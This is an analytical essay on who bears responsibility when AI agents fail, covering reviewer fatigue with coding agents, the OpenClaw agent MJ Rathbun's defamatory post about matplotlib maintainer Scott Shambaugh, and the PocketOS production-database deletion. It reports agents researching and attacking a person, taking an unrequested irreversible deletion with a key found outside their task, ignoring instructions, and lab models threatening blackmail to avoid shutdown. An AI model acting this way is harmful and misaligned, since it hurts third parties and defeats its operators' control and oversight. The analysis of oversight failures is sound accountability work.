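Developers tended to trust agents when working with languages or libraries they did not know. One had released a feature written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, and said they had reviewed every line and it all "looked legit". Another usually had to trust the model about software libraries they had never used. Dhanorkar and colleagues see signs of automation bias here, the tendency to accept what a machine proposes despite evidence that it is wrong. But these developers may not have been able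 to recognise such evidence, and that affects what they can be blamed for. It would be harsh to blame the first developer for missing a flaw that only an experienced Go programmer would notice. However, they still chose to release code they were not qualified to judge, and they could have asked someone who knew Go to review it.

One participant did read and approve every line, because colleagues relied on them to know exactly how the code worked. Full review is possible, at least for someone with a strong professional reason to do it, but it is slow. Participants found the agent's code harder to read than their own, and each time they asked for a correction, they had to review everything again in case the agent had changed something else.

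Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. That seems fair when the stakes are low, and participants checked prototypes less carefully than code for established products. But the researchers recorded only what people said they did, not how many errors each shortcut let through. The tasks were also small, so the interviews probably understate how hard it is to review a long job.

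A very small observational study found a similar pattern. In *I'm Not Reading All of That*, Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026) watched four software engineers use an agent to write a script that copied data between spreadsheets. The engineers paid attention during planning, but less once the agent began to work. Two looked away from the screen, and another made the remark that gave the paper its title. Afterwards, none could say how many functions the script contained, and only two understood what the first one did. These questions are an imperfect measure of care, because someone can check a spreadsheet properly without counting functions. It is more telling that the engineers looked closely at the process only when the output was wrong.

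*Hedwig* (2026), a paper on adjusting how much freedom coding agents have, includes a survey of 21 experienced users. Thirteen worried about subtle bugs that pass review, and 12 about losing their understanding of their own code. Even so, 11 preferred the agent to check in only at key milestones.

### Whether using agents weakens the reviewer

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue that using agents weakens the abilities people need to oversee them. A reviewer needs attention, critical judgement and knowledge of the task, and people maintain these partly by doing the task themselves. Reviewers lose that practice when an agent does the task, and they have little reason to stay alert if it seldom fails, so they are badly prepared when a rare and serious failure occurs.

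The argument goes back to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of automation*, which is about people who supervise automated industrial processes. Someone who seldom controls a plant by hand loses the skill to do so, yet has to take over when the plant behaves abnormally and the job is hardest. This problem gets worse as the automation becomes more capable.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper without new measurements, and some of its claims are much better supported than others. The best supported is that people's attention falls during a session. Catalan and colleagues saw this with an agent, and in Anthropic's experiment testers refused fewer dangerous commands after answering many prompts. Research on other automation, including the supervision of unmanned vehicles and self-driving cars, also supports this claim.

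Lasting loss of skill is much less certain, because the paper cites no study that measured it in people who supervise agents. It relies on studies of other kinds of AI use, including an observational study of deskilling among doctors who had used AI during colonoscopies. It also cites early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Reduced connectivity during a task does not establish a lasting loss of ability, since people presumably also do less mental work while using a calculator. To settle the question for agents, researchers would have to test reviewers before and after months of use and compare them with similar people who worked without agents.

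Loss of skill is also easy to confuse with unfamiliarity. One developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed spent a long time changing a font size because an agent had written the code. That developer may have been as good a programmer as ever, but did not know this program. Unfamiliarity begins as soon as an agent does the work, so it can weaken a review even if the reviewer's long-term skills don't decline.

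The most speculative claim is that tired reviewers could skew how models are trained. Developers often train models on human approval, so if tired reviewers approve whatever sounds confident, training could favour confident summaries over ones that help people find mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues call this a potential feedback loop. In support, they cite research that found users prefer and trust chatbots that flatter them.

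### Remedies and the evidence for them

Mitchell and colleagues assign some remedies to developers, who design what a reviewer sees and when, and others to deployers, who organise the reviewer's work. Most of the evidence they cite comes from fields other than agent supervision.

| Remedy | Who would apply it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation | Developer | Experiments on AI-assisted decisions, in which similar measures reduced overreliance |
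| The agent pauses for explicit verification before a consequential action | Developer | Recent work on agents, though Anthropic's experiment suggests that people approve most dangerous actions anyway |
| Breaks, and rotation between tasks | Deployer | Studies of vigilance and of people monitoring automated systems |
| Regular practice without the agent | Deployer | Concern about lost expertise, but no trial with people who supervise agents |
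| Planted errors that test whether the reviewer notices | Deployer | Experience with airport baggage screening |
| Reviewers who gain nothing from approving the work | Deployer | Reasoning about incentives |

Recording a view first would have suited the laboratory. A scientist who had written "average each fly, then the group" before opening the agent's file would have had a method, as well as a number, to compare with the agent's. But people may dislike such steps. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that users prefer systems that let them rely too much on the machine.

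Rotating reviewers between projects could reduce fatigue, but might leave them less familiar with each project. Practising without the agent takes some of the time the agent saves. It is easiest to justify when the reviewer may have to take over the work, or when nobody else in the organisation still knows how to do it.

Planted errors are the most useful of these remedies for deciding who is responsible, because they measure how well reviewers catch mistakes. Anthropic's swapped prompt was one such test. If a company finds that its reviewers miss most planted errors, it can no longer claim in good faith that review makes the agent safe. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is also workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to judge staff instead of improving oversight. An employer that punished reviewers for missing planted errors without giving them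 time to look properly would be making them moral crumple zones.

Passi and Singh put more weight on authority. They want deployers to specify who can halt an agent, withdraw its passwords or require it to repeat a task, and to make review part of someone's job, with time set aside for it. Otherwise, a reviewer may find a problem but be unable to act on it.

### Better agents and full autonomy

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions. They add that agents are improving faster than researchers can study their effects on people. The first reply is stronger. Still, some adaptation seems likely, and the rise in interruptions among experienced Claude Code users may be an example.

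Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with another objection, that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. But they point out that a tired reviewer has to read the explanations too, and that a fluent explanation can increase trust in a wrong answer. Better software also cannot give a reviewer more time or expertise.

The hardest objection is that better agents need less oversight. One version is that technical progress in making AI systems do what people want will make human oversight obsolete. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated such progress, that safety rules require oversight now, and that some failures are inevitable in systems that serve people with conflicting needs. These replies do not fully answer the weaker claim that a better agent can be safer even if its reviewer becomes worse.

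Suppose an agent makes mistakes in 100 of 1,000 jobs and an alert reviewer catches 80 of them, so 20 get through. A better agent makes mistakes in only 10 jobs, but its reviewer has grown inattentive and catches 2, so 8 get through. The better agent causes less harm overall, unless its remaining mistakes are much more serious or its users give it riskier work, but the reviewer now contributes very little to that safety. A company might reasonably choose the better agent, but it could not then fairly blame the reviewer for the 8 mistakes just because a person was checking. They would result mainly from the company's own decision to rely on the agent.

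Mitchell and Ghosh had already taken a stronger position in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, which they wrote with Alexandra Sasha Luccioni and Giada Pistilli. They argue that the risks to people grow as they give up more control, so developers should not build agents that operate entirely without human control. In the later paper, Mitchell and Ghosh instead call for better support for human overseers, which assumes that people will keep using agents with some autonomy.

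The evidence on review makes it hard to say which agents are fully autonomous. A coding agent formally has a human supervisor even if that person accepts everything that passes the tests, so a ban on unsupervised agents might not affect it. An agent with no supervisor could do little damage if it worked on a copy of the data and had no access to anything else. A rule based only on whether a person was supervising would treat the second agent as more dangerous, even if the first could delete a company's live database.

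## The matplotlib agent and its absent operator

Programmers who skim an agent's code still see some of it before anyone else uses it. In February 2026, an agent named MJ Rathbun published a post personally attacking a volunteer programmer. Its operator, who had told the agent not to ask, says they read none of the post beforehand.

MJ Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, free software that connects an AI model to a computer and to messaging apps. An OpenClaw agent has its own files and memory and keeps running even when nobody is talking to it, according to *OpenClaw AI Agents* by Bau Lab, a research group at Northeastern University.

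### From a code change to an attack

Matplotlib is a plotting library for the programming language Python, with about 130 million downloads a month. On 10 February, the agent sent the project a pull request, a proposed code change that maintainers can accept or close. The change was meant to make the library slightly faster. *First Open Source Contribution* (Rathbun, 2026), a post on the agent's blog, describes a failed first attempt that mechanically replaced one function in 52 places. The agent then cut the change down to three places it judged safe.

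Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request. He explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that matplotlib requires a human who can show that they understand any new code. He had also set this task aside for beginners. In a follow-up post, he says that writing up the task took him longer than making the change himself would have.

The agent searched through Scott Shambaugh's past contributions, looked for personal information about him online and published a post of about 1,100 words titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". The post accused him of prejudice and insecurity, and presented invented details as facts. The agent then linked to it in a comment under the closed request, writing "Judge the code, not the coder" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*).

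Rathbun (2026), in *Two Hours of War*, calls this a "counterattack" and lists next steps, including watching whether Shambaugh "doubles down". It complains that matplotlib had accepted his 25% speedup but closed the agent's 36% one. But the copy of the request in Longterm Wiki's *PR #31132* credits the 36% figure to the task description, and Shambaugh says he ran those benchmarks, so the agent was using his own measurement against him.

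The agent soon published an apology, but the attack stayed online. On 15 February, the agent was still checking its open requests every 30 minutes, according to another post on its blog, *The Complexity of Community* (2026). A bot had proposed deleting the attack to comply with the terms of OpenRouter, the service that gave the agent access to AI models. The agent leaned towards accepting, but planned to archive the text elsewhere first.

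### What the operator says they did

The operator came forward anonymously about six days after the attack. Shambaugh's fourth post on the case, reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), quotes the operator's statement, which describes a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could find and fix bugs in scientific software. The operator told the agent to schedule and manage its own reminders to look for projects, submit code and respond to comments. They also told it to blog about its work so that they could read the blog instead of receiving messages. When the agent did tell them about a comment, they usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

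The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before publication. One line of the statement reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but it sits between two denials and is almost certainly missing a "not". The operator says they replied only "you should act more professional" when the agent reported negative reactions to its post. They do not explain why they kept it running for another six days.

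The operator had taken more care to protect themselves. They ran the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which kept it away from their personal data. They also switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

### The personality file

OpenClaw agents read a text file called SOUL.md, which shapes how they behave, at the start of each session. Rathbun's copy calls the agent a "scientific programming God". It contains instructions to have strong opinions, call things out, support free speech and, under the heading "Don't stand down", push back against people who try to intimidate it. Its limits read, "Don't be an asshole. Don't leak private shit. Everything else is fair game." The agent could edit the file as long as it told the user. According to Shambaugh, the operator does not know when the lines about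 standing down and free speech appeared, so the agent may have written them.

The permission to edit and the advice to have opinions both come from OpenClaw's default *SOUL.md*. That file also contains the lines "Be careful with external actions (emails, tweets, anything public)" and "When in doubt, ask before acting externally," but Rathbun's file has neither.

This difference counts against the operator only if the default contained such warnings in February, and OpenClaw has since changed the wording. Another version, OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template*, has "Check before public or outbound actions nobody asked for." The copy closest to the event is *SOUL.md* (2026), which a user saved on 25 March, six weeks after the attack. It already includes an instruction to be careful with external actions. It also shares phrases with Rathbun's file that the other copy lacks, such as "Then ask if you're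 stuck", which suggests that Rathbun's file came from a similar version. Shambaugh quoted parts of the default in mid-February, but not the part about public actions. The warning was therefore probably in the original file, and either the operator removed a precaution they had seen, or the agent removed it because the operator let it rewrite its own limits without checking.

The agent may have had a warning in another file, because OpenClaw's guide to personality files recommends keeping operating rules separate. The guide also advises users whose agents reply in public to make sure the tone fits.

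### Whether the agent acted alone

Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent wrote and published the attack without instruction or approval, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a human was posing as an agent. He thinks the operator probably wrote several of the combative lines, the agent changed others, and nobody ordered the attack.

Shambaugh's best-known evidence is a record of the agent's activity on GitHub, the site where matplotlib develops its code. The record appears in his third post, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, and shows the agent working at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The agent published the attack eight hours into that period. This is good evidence against a human typing everything, since a person would have needed to sleep, but much weaker evidence against an operator sending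 one message at the right moment, which Shambaugh accepts could have happened.

The speed of the research and writing likewise indicates that a machine wrote the text, but not whose idea it was. The agent's later conduct is more useful evidence. It apologised and attacked nobody else, which would be odd if someone were using it to stir up trouble. The operator's statement also has spelling mistakes and a wandering style, unlike the agent's posts. However, the operator is anonymous, had a reason to play down their role and waited six days before making the statement. There was also money to be made, since somebody launched a cryptocurrency named after the agent within a couple of hours of the story spreading, though Shambaugh suspects unconnected opportunists.

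Shambaugh also cites as evidence the matching versions of the personality file that the operator and the agent published. That adds little, because the operator controlled both accounts, and the agent's version lacked the last several lines. He mentions an early Tsinghua University study that estimated that humans pretending to be bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. If that is typical, an observer should initially be quite suspicious that a human was involved. Willison similarly wrote that the attack looked like something an OpenClaw agent might do alone, but that prompting one to do it would be trivial.

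Outsiders can see what the agent did on GitHub and on its blog, but they don't have its messages with the operator, the earlier versions of its personality file, or a list of which model produced which post. The operator could publish these, but without an independent copy nobody could rule out alterations. Shambaugh's percentages are an informed guess by the person the agent attacked, and further analysis of the public record is unlikely to settle the matter.

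### Control and knowledge, before and after

If the operator's account is true, they did not know that the agent was writing about Shambaugh, so they had no chance to object. Like the office manager at lunch, they meet neither condition for the act of publishing.

The operator's control over the delegation is easier to establish than hers. The agent attacked Shambaugh using a GitHub account and a blog that it had for posting in public, so no hidden access rights were involved. The operator could have had it save posts as drafts, forbidden it to write about named people, or answered when it asked what to do. The blog was a particularly bad way to monitor the agent because everyone else could read a post as soon as the operator could. A private log would have given the operator the same information without publishing anything.

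Once the agent had reported the negative reactions, the operator knew that something had gone wrong. They either knew what the post said or could have found out by spending about five minutes reading it. They also had control, because they could have stopped the agent, and they could have taken the post down, since they later published their own statement on the same blog. Their blame for leaving the attack online is therefore clearer than their blame for the attack itself. It also does not depend on how much weight one gives to Shambaugh's 75%, because an operator who had ordered the attack would be just as responsible for leaving it up.

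The agent defended its operator in a comment that Shambaugh quotes in his third post. It argued that a boss can retrain or dismiss a subordinate who misbehaves, whereas an operator can do little more than add a note to an agent's instructions. Shambaugh calls the comment confused. An operator in fact has more power over an agent than an employer has over an employee, because the operator can rewrite the agent's character, cut off its access to a blog or switch it off.

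### Choosing not to look

The office manager didn't know about step 187 because she was away from her desk. Rathbun's operator told the agent to stop bringing them questions. Does choosing not to know make the operator less to blame, or more?

The operator seems less blameworthy than someone who knew what the agent was doing, partly because they never formed a wish to hurt anybody. A person who tells an agent to humiliate a critic is surely worse than one who fails to notice that it has done so, and treating chosen ignorance as equal to knowledge would erase that difference. Motive matters too. Some people avoid finding things out because they suspect something bad and want to be able to deny it later, but this operator seems mainly to have wanted to see what an agent could do alone. Shambaugh observes that people like OpenClaw agents partly because they are hands-off, and that they start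 one and come back a week later to see what it has done. Leaving an agent unwatched is therefore an ordinary way to use the product, and not obviously an attempt to avoid the truth.

But ignorance is a poor excuse when a person has arranged it. The operator had instructed the agent not to consult them, so they cannot complain that nobody told them about the post, just as a drunk driver cannot blame slow reactions. A programmer who faces 200 permission prompts a day has a real excuse for skimming, but this operator sent replies of five to ten words and would have had to read only one short article.

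Excusing operators for what they didn't know would also give them a reason not to monitor their agents. In a forum discussion of the case, the commenter fl0ki argued that excusing people for what their agents write would let anyone blame abuse on an agent, since nobody could conclusively prove who had written it.

The arguments on both sides are compatible if the operator is to blame for deciding not to look. The operator is less to blame than someone who ordered the attack, but more to blame than someone who read the agent's posts and missed one. How much more depends on how much danger the operator should have foreseen in not checking.

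### Whether the operator could have foreseen the attack

Shambaugh knew of no earlier case in which an agent outside a laboratory had attacked someone's reputation to get its way. OpenClaw had been in wide use for only a couple of weeks. Theahura, a commentator he quotes, calls the personality file "a very tame configuration" because it contained no instruction to be malicious. Nor did it use the usual tricks for getting round a model's safety training. The public warnings were mostly about other dangers. On 30 January, Willison had picked this class of software as the most likely to cause a disaster, but he was worried about prompt injection, in which hostile text hijacks an agent.

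Two precedents were closer. In 2025, Anthropic had reported laboratory tests in which AI models threatened to reveal an affair to avoid being shut down, though it called the scenarios contrived and extremely unlikely. In December, agents from the AI Village project had pestered well-known open-source developers with unwanted "acts of kindness". The tests showed that a model might threaten a person who stood in its way, and the AI Village case showed that agents with little supervision can bother strangers. It would be harsh to expect a hobbyist to have connected the two.

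The operator's set-up gave more reason to expect trouble than either precedent did. Maintainers reject code all the time, so the agent was certain to have some rejected. It had instructions not to back down and to blog about its dealings on GitHub, and nobody checked what it posted. The operator could have expected such an agent to publish something unfair about somebody sooner or later, even without predicting a 1,100-word attack on Scott Shambaugh. That broader risk is enough to make the delegation careless, just as the office manager needed to know only that her agent could delete files.

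In their statement, the operator said they had expected that, at worst, maintainers would close the request and block the account. But they ran the agent on an isolated machine, which shows they expected it might misbehave and protected themselves, but not strangers, from the harm.

If the agent wrote the combative lines itself, the attack was harder to foresee, because the operator had started a milder agent. But the operator had still let it rewrite its own character, and could have reread a one-page file occasionally. Some responsibility would also fall on OpenClaw, which by default invites an agent to edit the document that contains its warnings.

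### A responsible person out of reach

On this account there was no responsibility gap in Matthias's sense. One person chose the agent's task and powers, decided not to supervise it, and then left its attack online. But Shambaugh had no way to reach that person. The case is almost the reverse of a moral crumple zone, because someone who had a good deal of control escaped the consequences.

Shambaugh wrote in his first post that whoever deploys an agent is responsible for it "in theory", but that finding out whose computer it runs on is impossible in practice. Installing OpenClaw requires no registration, and Moltbook requires only an unverified X account. GitHub's terms make whoever registers an automated account responsible for what it does, but that is of little use to a victim who can't find out who registered it. Shambaugh had to publish an appeal asking the operator to get in touch,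 anonymously if they preferred. He got an explanation only because the operator chose to give one. He also got an apology, which The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize." He asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its GitHub activity stopped, but he could not have forced the operator to do any of this.

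The technology news site Ars Technica covered the attack in an article containing quotations from Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. Ars Technica withdrew the article and admitted the error, and the reporter apologised by name. Readers knew whom to blame and left more than 1,300 comments. Shambaugh regards this as the system working, since a publication and a reporter with reputations to lose had to answer for what they had published. Vallor and Vierkant's point about vulnerability applies instead to the agent's attack, because the operator, the only person who could have felt reproach for it, had stayed out of reach.

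Meanwhile, the damage continued. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, mostly where people had followed a link straight to its blog. He had the time and expertise to spend hours that day drafting a reply, but he thinks most targets would be less prepared.

### Proposals to tie agents to people

In his third post, Shambaugh calls for rules that would identify AI agents, trace their owners and make operators liable. He wants platforms to be required to enforce these rules, but he does not work out the details. In his case, tracing the owner would have helped, because liability rules do little when nobody can identify the operator. A label identifying the agent as an AI would have added nothing, because its website already said it was one, and he had closed its request for that reason.

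Matplotlib already had a modest version of this. It requires a human to understand each contribution, so that every change has a person who can answer for it, and the agent attacked Shambaugh for enforcing that rule. A project can refuse an agent's code, but it can't control what the agent then publishes on a blog.

A platform could do more by requiring anyone who connects an agent to an account to verify their identity, and keeping the name private unless a court or a formal complaints process asked for it. Privacy would matter because strangers would otherwise probably try to track down the operator themselves. Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location and withheld them for fear of a witch hunt. Verification would still put off some honest contributors, since many people write open-source software under pseudonyms for good reasons. A platform would also have to tell agents from people,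 and an operator could avoid the rule by claiming that a person was using the account.

Shambaugh points out that no central company can shut these agents down, because they run on personal computers and some use models that anyone can download. That is true of OpenClaw in general, but Rathbun depended on commercial services. In its post of 15 February, Rathbun treats losing access to OpenRouter as a serious threat, so a supplier could have put pressure on it without knowing who ran it. An operator running a capable model on their own machine would not face that pressure.

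Traceability would be least effective against people who set out to harass someone, because they would lie about who they were. It should work better on careless operators, who aren't trying to hide but see no reason to check on their agents. If Rathbun's operator is telling the truth, they were careless in this way, and might have read the post if they had known a complaint could be traced to them.

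## The PocketOS deletion and the agent's unknown reach

MJ Rathbun's operator had given the agent a blog, so they knew it could publish. Jer Crane says he did not know that a coding agent working on his company's software could delete the company's data. Crane founded PocketOS, a small American firm that makes software for car rental businesses to manage reservations, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, while working on an unrelated job, the coding agent deleted the firm's production database, which held the live data its customers relied on.

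### From a test environment to the live database

PocketOS was using Cursor, Anysphere's programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. As Crane recounts in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the software for testing changes before customers see them. It ran into a mismatch of credentials, the passwords and keys that programs use to identify themselves. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a block of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway, though nobody had asked it to delete anything.

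The agent needed a key to do this, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane's firm had created that key to add and remove web domains. The agent used it to send Railway a single command. In nine seconds, according to Crane, that command deleted the volume holding the production database, apparently along with its backups.

Crane's post places the deletion on the afternoon of Friday 24 April, and Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* gives the same date. The date 25 April also circulates, but Baba Aissa (2026) notes in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* that this is when Crane published his post.

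The length of the outage is less clear. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an AI-generated entry in a monitor of AI incidents, gives it as 30 hours. Crane's "30+ hours" was how long he had waited for Railway to tell him whether it could recover the data, and he does not say how long the outage lasted. By the time he posted, PocketOS was running again from its most recent separate backup, which was three months old.

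Everything since then was missing. On Saturday morning, rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars, and Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. On 27 April, he announced that Railway had recovered the data. The recovery was apparently complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026), so the records were missing for about three days.

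### How much of the story rests on Crane and the agent

Railway published its own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written by an employee, Mahmoud Abdelwahab. He confirms the command, the immediate deletion and the breadth of the key's access. Crane believed the backups were gone, but Abdelwahab writes that the deletion made them "look unavailable" on the customer's screen. He adds that Railway keeps separate "disaster backups" off site, but does not say which copy the company used to restore the data.

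Railway had no direct view of what happened on PocketOS's side, so the evidence for the nature of the task, the unrelated file and the absence of any request to delete is mainly Crane's word. According to ServiceNow's *Did you know Jer from PocketOS came to K26?*, he has since gone through the log of the Cursor session on screen in an interview with the software company. He supplied the log himself, but it is better evidence than his memory because it was recorded at the time.

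The agent's reasons are the least certain part of the incident. When Crane asked why it had deleted the volume, the agent answered that it had guessed, without checking, that the deletion would affect only staging. Crane calls this a written confession. Live Science points out that a model produces such text from patterns in its training data and the conversation, and that agents can tell users what they want to hear. Futurism considers Crane's account not wholly reliable because it depends so heavily on the agent's explanation.

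The agent also wrote that it had violated every principle it was given, but the rule it quoted forbids destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code. Deleting a volume at Railway is not a git command, so the rule's wording did not cover the worst thing the agent could do. A sensible employee would still have understood that the rule applied in spirit. Crane's responsibility does not depend much on the agent's reasons, because the key allowed the agent to delete the database whatever they were.

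### A key for domains that could delete anything

The agent was assigned a task in staging, but it could reach anything the keys on the machine gave access to. Railway's system checks whether a key is valid, not why its holder is using it, so it treated the agent's command like one from any of PocketOS's own scripts.

According to Railway's *Public API*, the current guide for programmers, an account key covers everything the user can access, a workspace key covers one team's projects, and a project key covers one environment, such as staging. Crane therefore exaggerates in complaining that every Railway key gives full control. Abdelwahab confirms that PocketOS's key was the broadest kind and writes that "the right scope existed".

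That is not quite right either, because these keys differ only in where they work. A key for staging alone would have kept the agent away from production, but PocketOS presumably needed to manage the domains of its live services. A key limited to production would probably still have been able to delete the production database. Other providers offer more precise limits. Cloudflare's *API tokens* describes keys for one of its products that customers can limit both to particular resources and to actions such as reading or writing. A "domains only" key would have needed a limit on actions, and Rentier Digital, a personal blog that is otherwise quite strict about developers' obligations, accepts Crane's complaint on this point as legitimate.

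Under the principle of least privilege, a person or program gets only the access its task needs. The staging task needed only staging credentials. Railway's keys made it hard to restrict the domain key's permissions, but Crane could still have limited the agent's access by keeping the key out of any file the agent could read.

Critics said PocketOS had given the agent too much access. "Didn't give it access, it found it," Crane replied, according to the Australian Computer Society article *Gone in 9 seconds*. Crane is right that the access was outside the scope PocketOS gave the agent, but his critics are right that the agent could reach too much. An agent that can read files and run commands can use any working key in those files, just as a house-sitter who finds the car keys can drive the car whether or not the owner offered it.

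Neither step-by-step approval nor a review of the logs would have revealed in time what the key could access. A prompt would have shown a command to delete a volume, identified by a string of letters and digits that didn't indicate it was in production. Nothing in the prompt would have corrected someone who believed the volume belonged to staging. An attentive person might still have refused, since nobody had asked for a deletion, but most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved commands that were clearly dangerous. The log could show what the key had done only after the data was gone.

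### An inventory of the agent's access

The direct way to find out what an agent can reach is to list every credential it can read and what each one permits. The table does this for PocketOS on the day of the deletion. The Railway key has several rows because the actions it allowed differed in how much harm they could do and in who could have known about them.

| Credential and power | What it permitted | Could PocketOS undo the result? | Who could have known beforehand |
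|---|---|---|---|
| Staging credentials | Work on the test copy, had they matched | Probably, since test data is usually replaceable | Crane |
| Railway key, used for domains | Adding and removing web domains | Yes, by restoring the domain settings | Crane |
| Railway key, used elsewhere in the account | Changes to any project, in staging or production | It depended on the change | Crane, from Railway's documentation |
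| Railway key, used to delete a volume | Immediate deletion of the live database | No, it needed Railway's help | Crane could have known that the key reached production; Railway knew how its system handled the deletion |
| The same deletion, effect on backups | Loss of access to the volume's backups | Only from the three-month-old copy | Crane, from Railway's documentation; Railway alone knew what its off-site copies held |
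| Any other keys in readable files | Unknown | Unknown | Crane, by searching the files |

Crane could have learned two of the most important facts from Railway's documentation. The first was that the key could delete things, which a reader could have inferred from the *Public API Reference*. In January 2026, it stated that a personal key had access to all of a user's resources and should not be shared, and that Railway's own dashboard, the website where customers manage their projects, ran on the same API. The second fact was stated under "Caveats" in Railway's *Backups*, which by February included the line "Wiping a volume deletes all backups."

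But people seldom look up how deletion works when they are making a key for web domains, and Abdelwahab concedes that the easiest path through Railway's screens produced a key with more access than the work required. Like Crane, a paying customer in jjao's forum thread *RAILWAY_API_TOKEN not Working* found the keys confusing, and admits to not having realised that workspace and account keys were different. The problem with the backups was easier to spot. Months before the deletion, tlonny had worked out that wiping production would also delete the backups, and asked on Railway's forum how to protect them from an accidental wipe, in *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*.

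Crane probably would not have learned through ordinary enquiry that the deletion would be immediate. When a customer deleted a volume in the dashboard, Railway waited 48 hours before destroying the data. Deletion by direct command had no waiting period, but a customer who knew about the dashboard's delay would reasonably have expected one. Even Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, seems to have been surprised. Crane quotes his first reply as "That 1000% shouldn't be possible." Crane could have found out by deleting a trial volume with the key, but few customers test how quickly their host destroys data.

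Crane also could not easily have known which commands Cursor's safeguards would block. He quotes Cursor documentation that describes guardrails that can stop actions harmful to production. Cursor was much better placed to know whether those guardrails would detect a deletion sent directly to another company's servers.

### The claims against each party

Much of the public blamed Crane. The headline of Baba Aissa's article translates as "It's entirely this guy's fault". In Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, Ram Varadarajan, who runs a security company, asks why anyone gave an agent production credentials without a "circuit breaker". The most serious charge has little to do with AI. PocketOS held records that other businesses needed every morning, and its only recent backups depended on the volume they were meant to protect. A tired employee with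 the same key could have caused the same loss. ACS reports that Crane did not know where the backups were, which his customers had no way to check but he could have found out in a few minutes.

Crane's best argument is that written instructions to a model are only advice, so the real limits have to be in the keys and the systems that accept them. He supports it with a list of earlier incidents in which Cursor agents ignored instructions, including one in December 2025 in which a user had typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". The argument is correct, but it also undermines his defence that he had configured the agent with explicit safety rules. He assembled the list within about a day of the deletion, so he could have found much of it before relying on those rules.

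Railway contributed more to the size of the loss than to its cause. It did not deploy the agent or leave the key in a file, but it let one command delete a database immediately, and it gave the name "backups" to copies that the same command could delete. It also knew that agents were using its platform and was promoting a connection for them that same week. Railway partly admitted its role in its reply, in which it extended the 48-hour delay to direct commands, delayed the deletion of backups too, and promised to make the choice of key clearer. Sarah Bedell, a marketer at Railway, attributed the long wait for an answer to a support engineer who had thought someone was already working on the ticket (Chandler, 2026, *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*).

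Bedell also spoke of a "rogue customer AI" that had been "granted" a key with full permissions, which puts the blame back on PocketOS. Abdelwahab recommends Railway's own connection for agents, which offers a fixed set of tools and leaves no keys on the customer's disk. He claims an agent therefore cannot "go rogue" there. But offering a safer connection does not stop an agent from using an old key left in a file, which is how PocketOS lost its database.

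Cursor and Anthropic are harder to assess because Tom's Hardware found no public statement from either company, and Anthropic had not yet replied to Live Science. If Cursor advertised protection for production systems that did not cover commands of this kind, it encouraged customers to be less careful than they should have been. It is unclear whether PocketOS had that protection switched on.

Anthropic could not have known about the key or Railway's missing delay. But it knew that its models sometimes go beyond what a user wants, and had said so in its March post on auto mode. A failed credential is an obvious point for an agent to stop and ask, and Anthropic had more influence than PocketOS over whether its model would do so. Crane left the model's share of the blame for a later article.

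Each party therefore knew something the others did not. Railway knew how deletion worked, Cursor and Anthropic knew how agents behave when they get stuck, and PocketOS knew, or could have known, where its keys were. Nobody understood the whole system, which looks like a responsibility gap on Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, but their test also counts what a person is in a position to understand. Even without knowing about the missing delay, Crane could have seen that an agent should not be able to reach an account-wide key while his customers' records had no recent separate copy. This makes him responsible for exposing those records to the risk, though Railway deserves much of the blame for how much a single mistake could destroy.

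### What knowing an agent's reach would cost a small firm

Should a deployer have to know an agent's reach, or only its scope? If knowing the scope is enough, a small firm has to do little more than write clear instructions. This standard has some appeal, because small firms pay companies like Railway so that they don't have to understand how servers work. Abdelwahab notes that many of Railway's customers now arrive through an agent and vary much more in experience than the platform's designers expected.

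These savings harm other people. The rental firms had no say in where PocketOS kept its keys, but they were left without their bookings when customers came to the counter. A firm that had to know only its agent's scope would also have little reason to look for stray keys, since finding one would make it harder to plead ignorance later. A small firm can't count on getting its data back, either. After Railway's post appeared, docrocket-mad asked in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* for the same check of the off-site copies and had to press Railway not to close the request.

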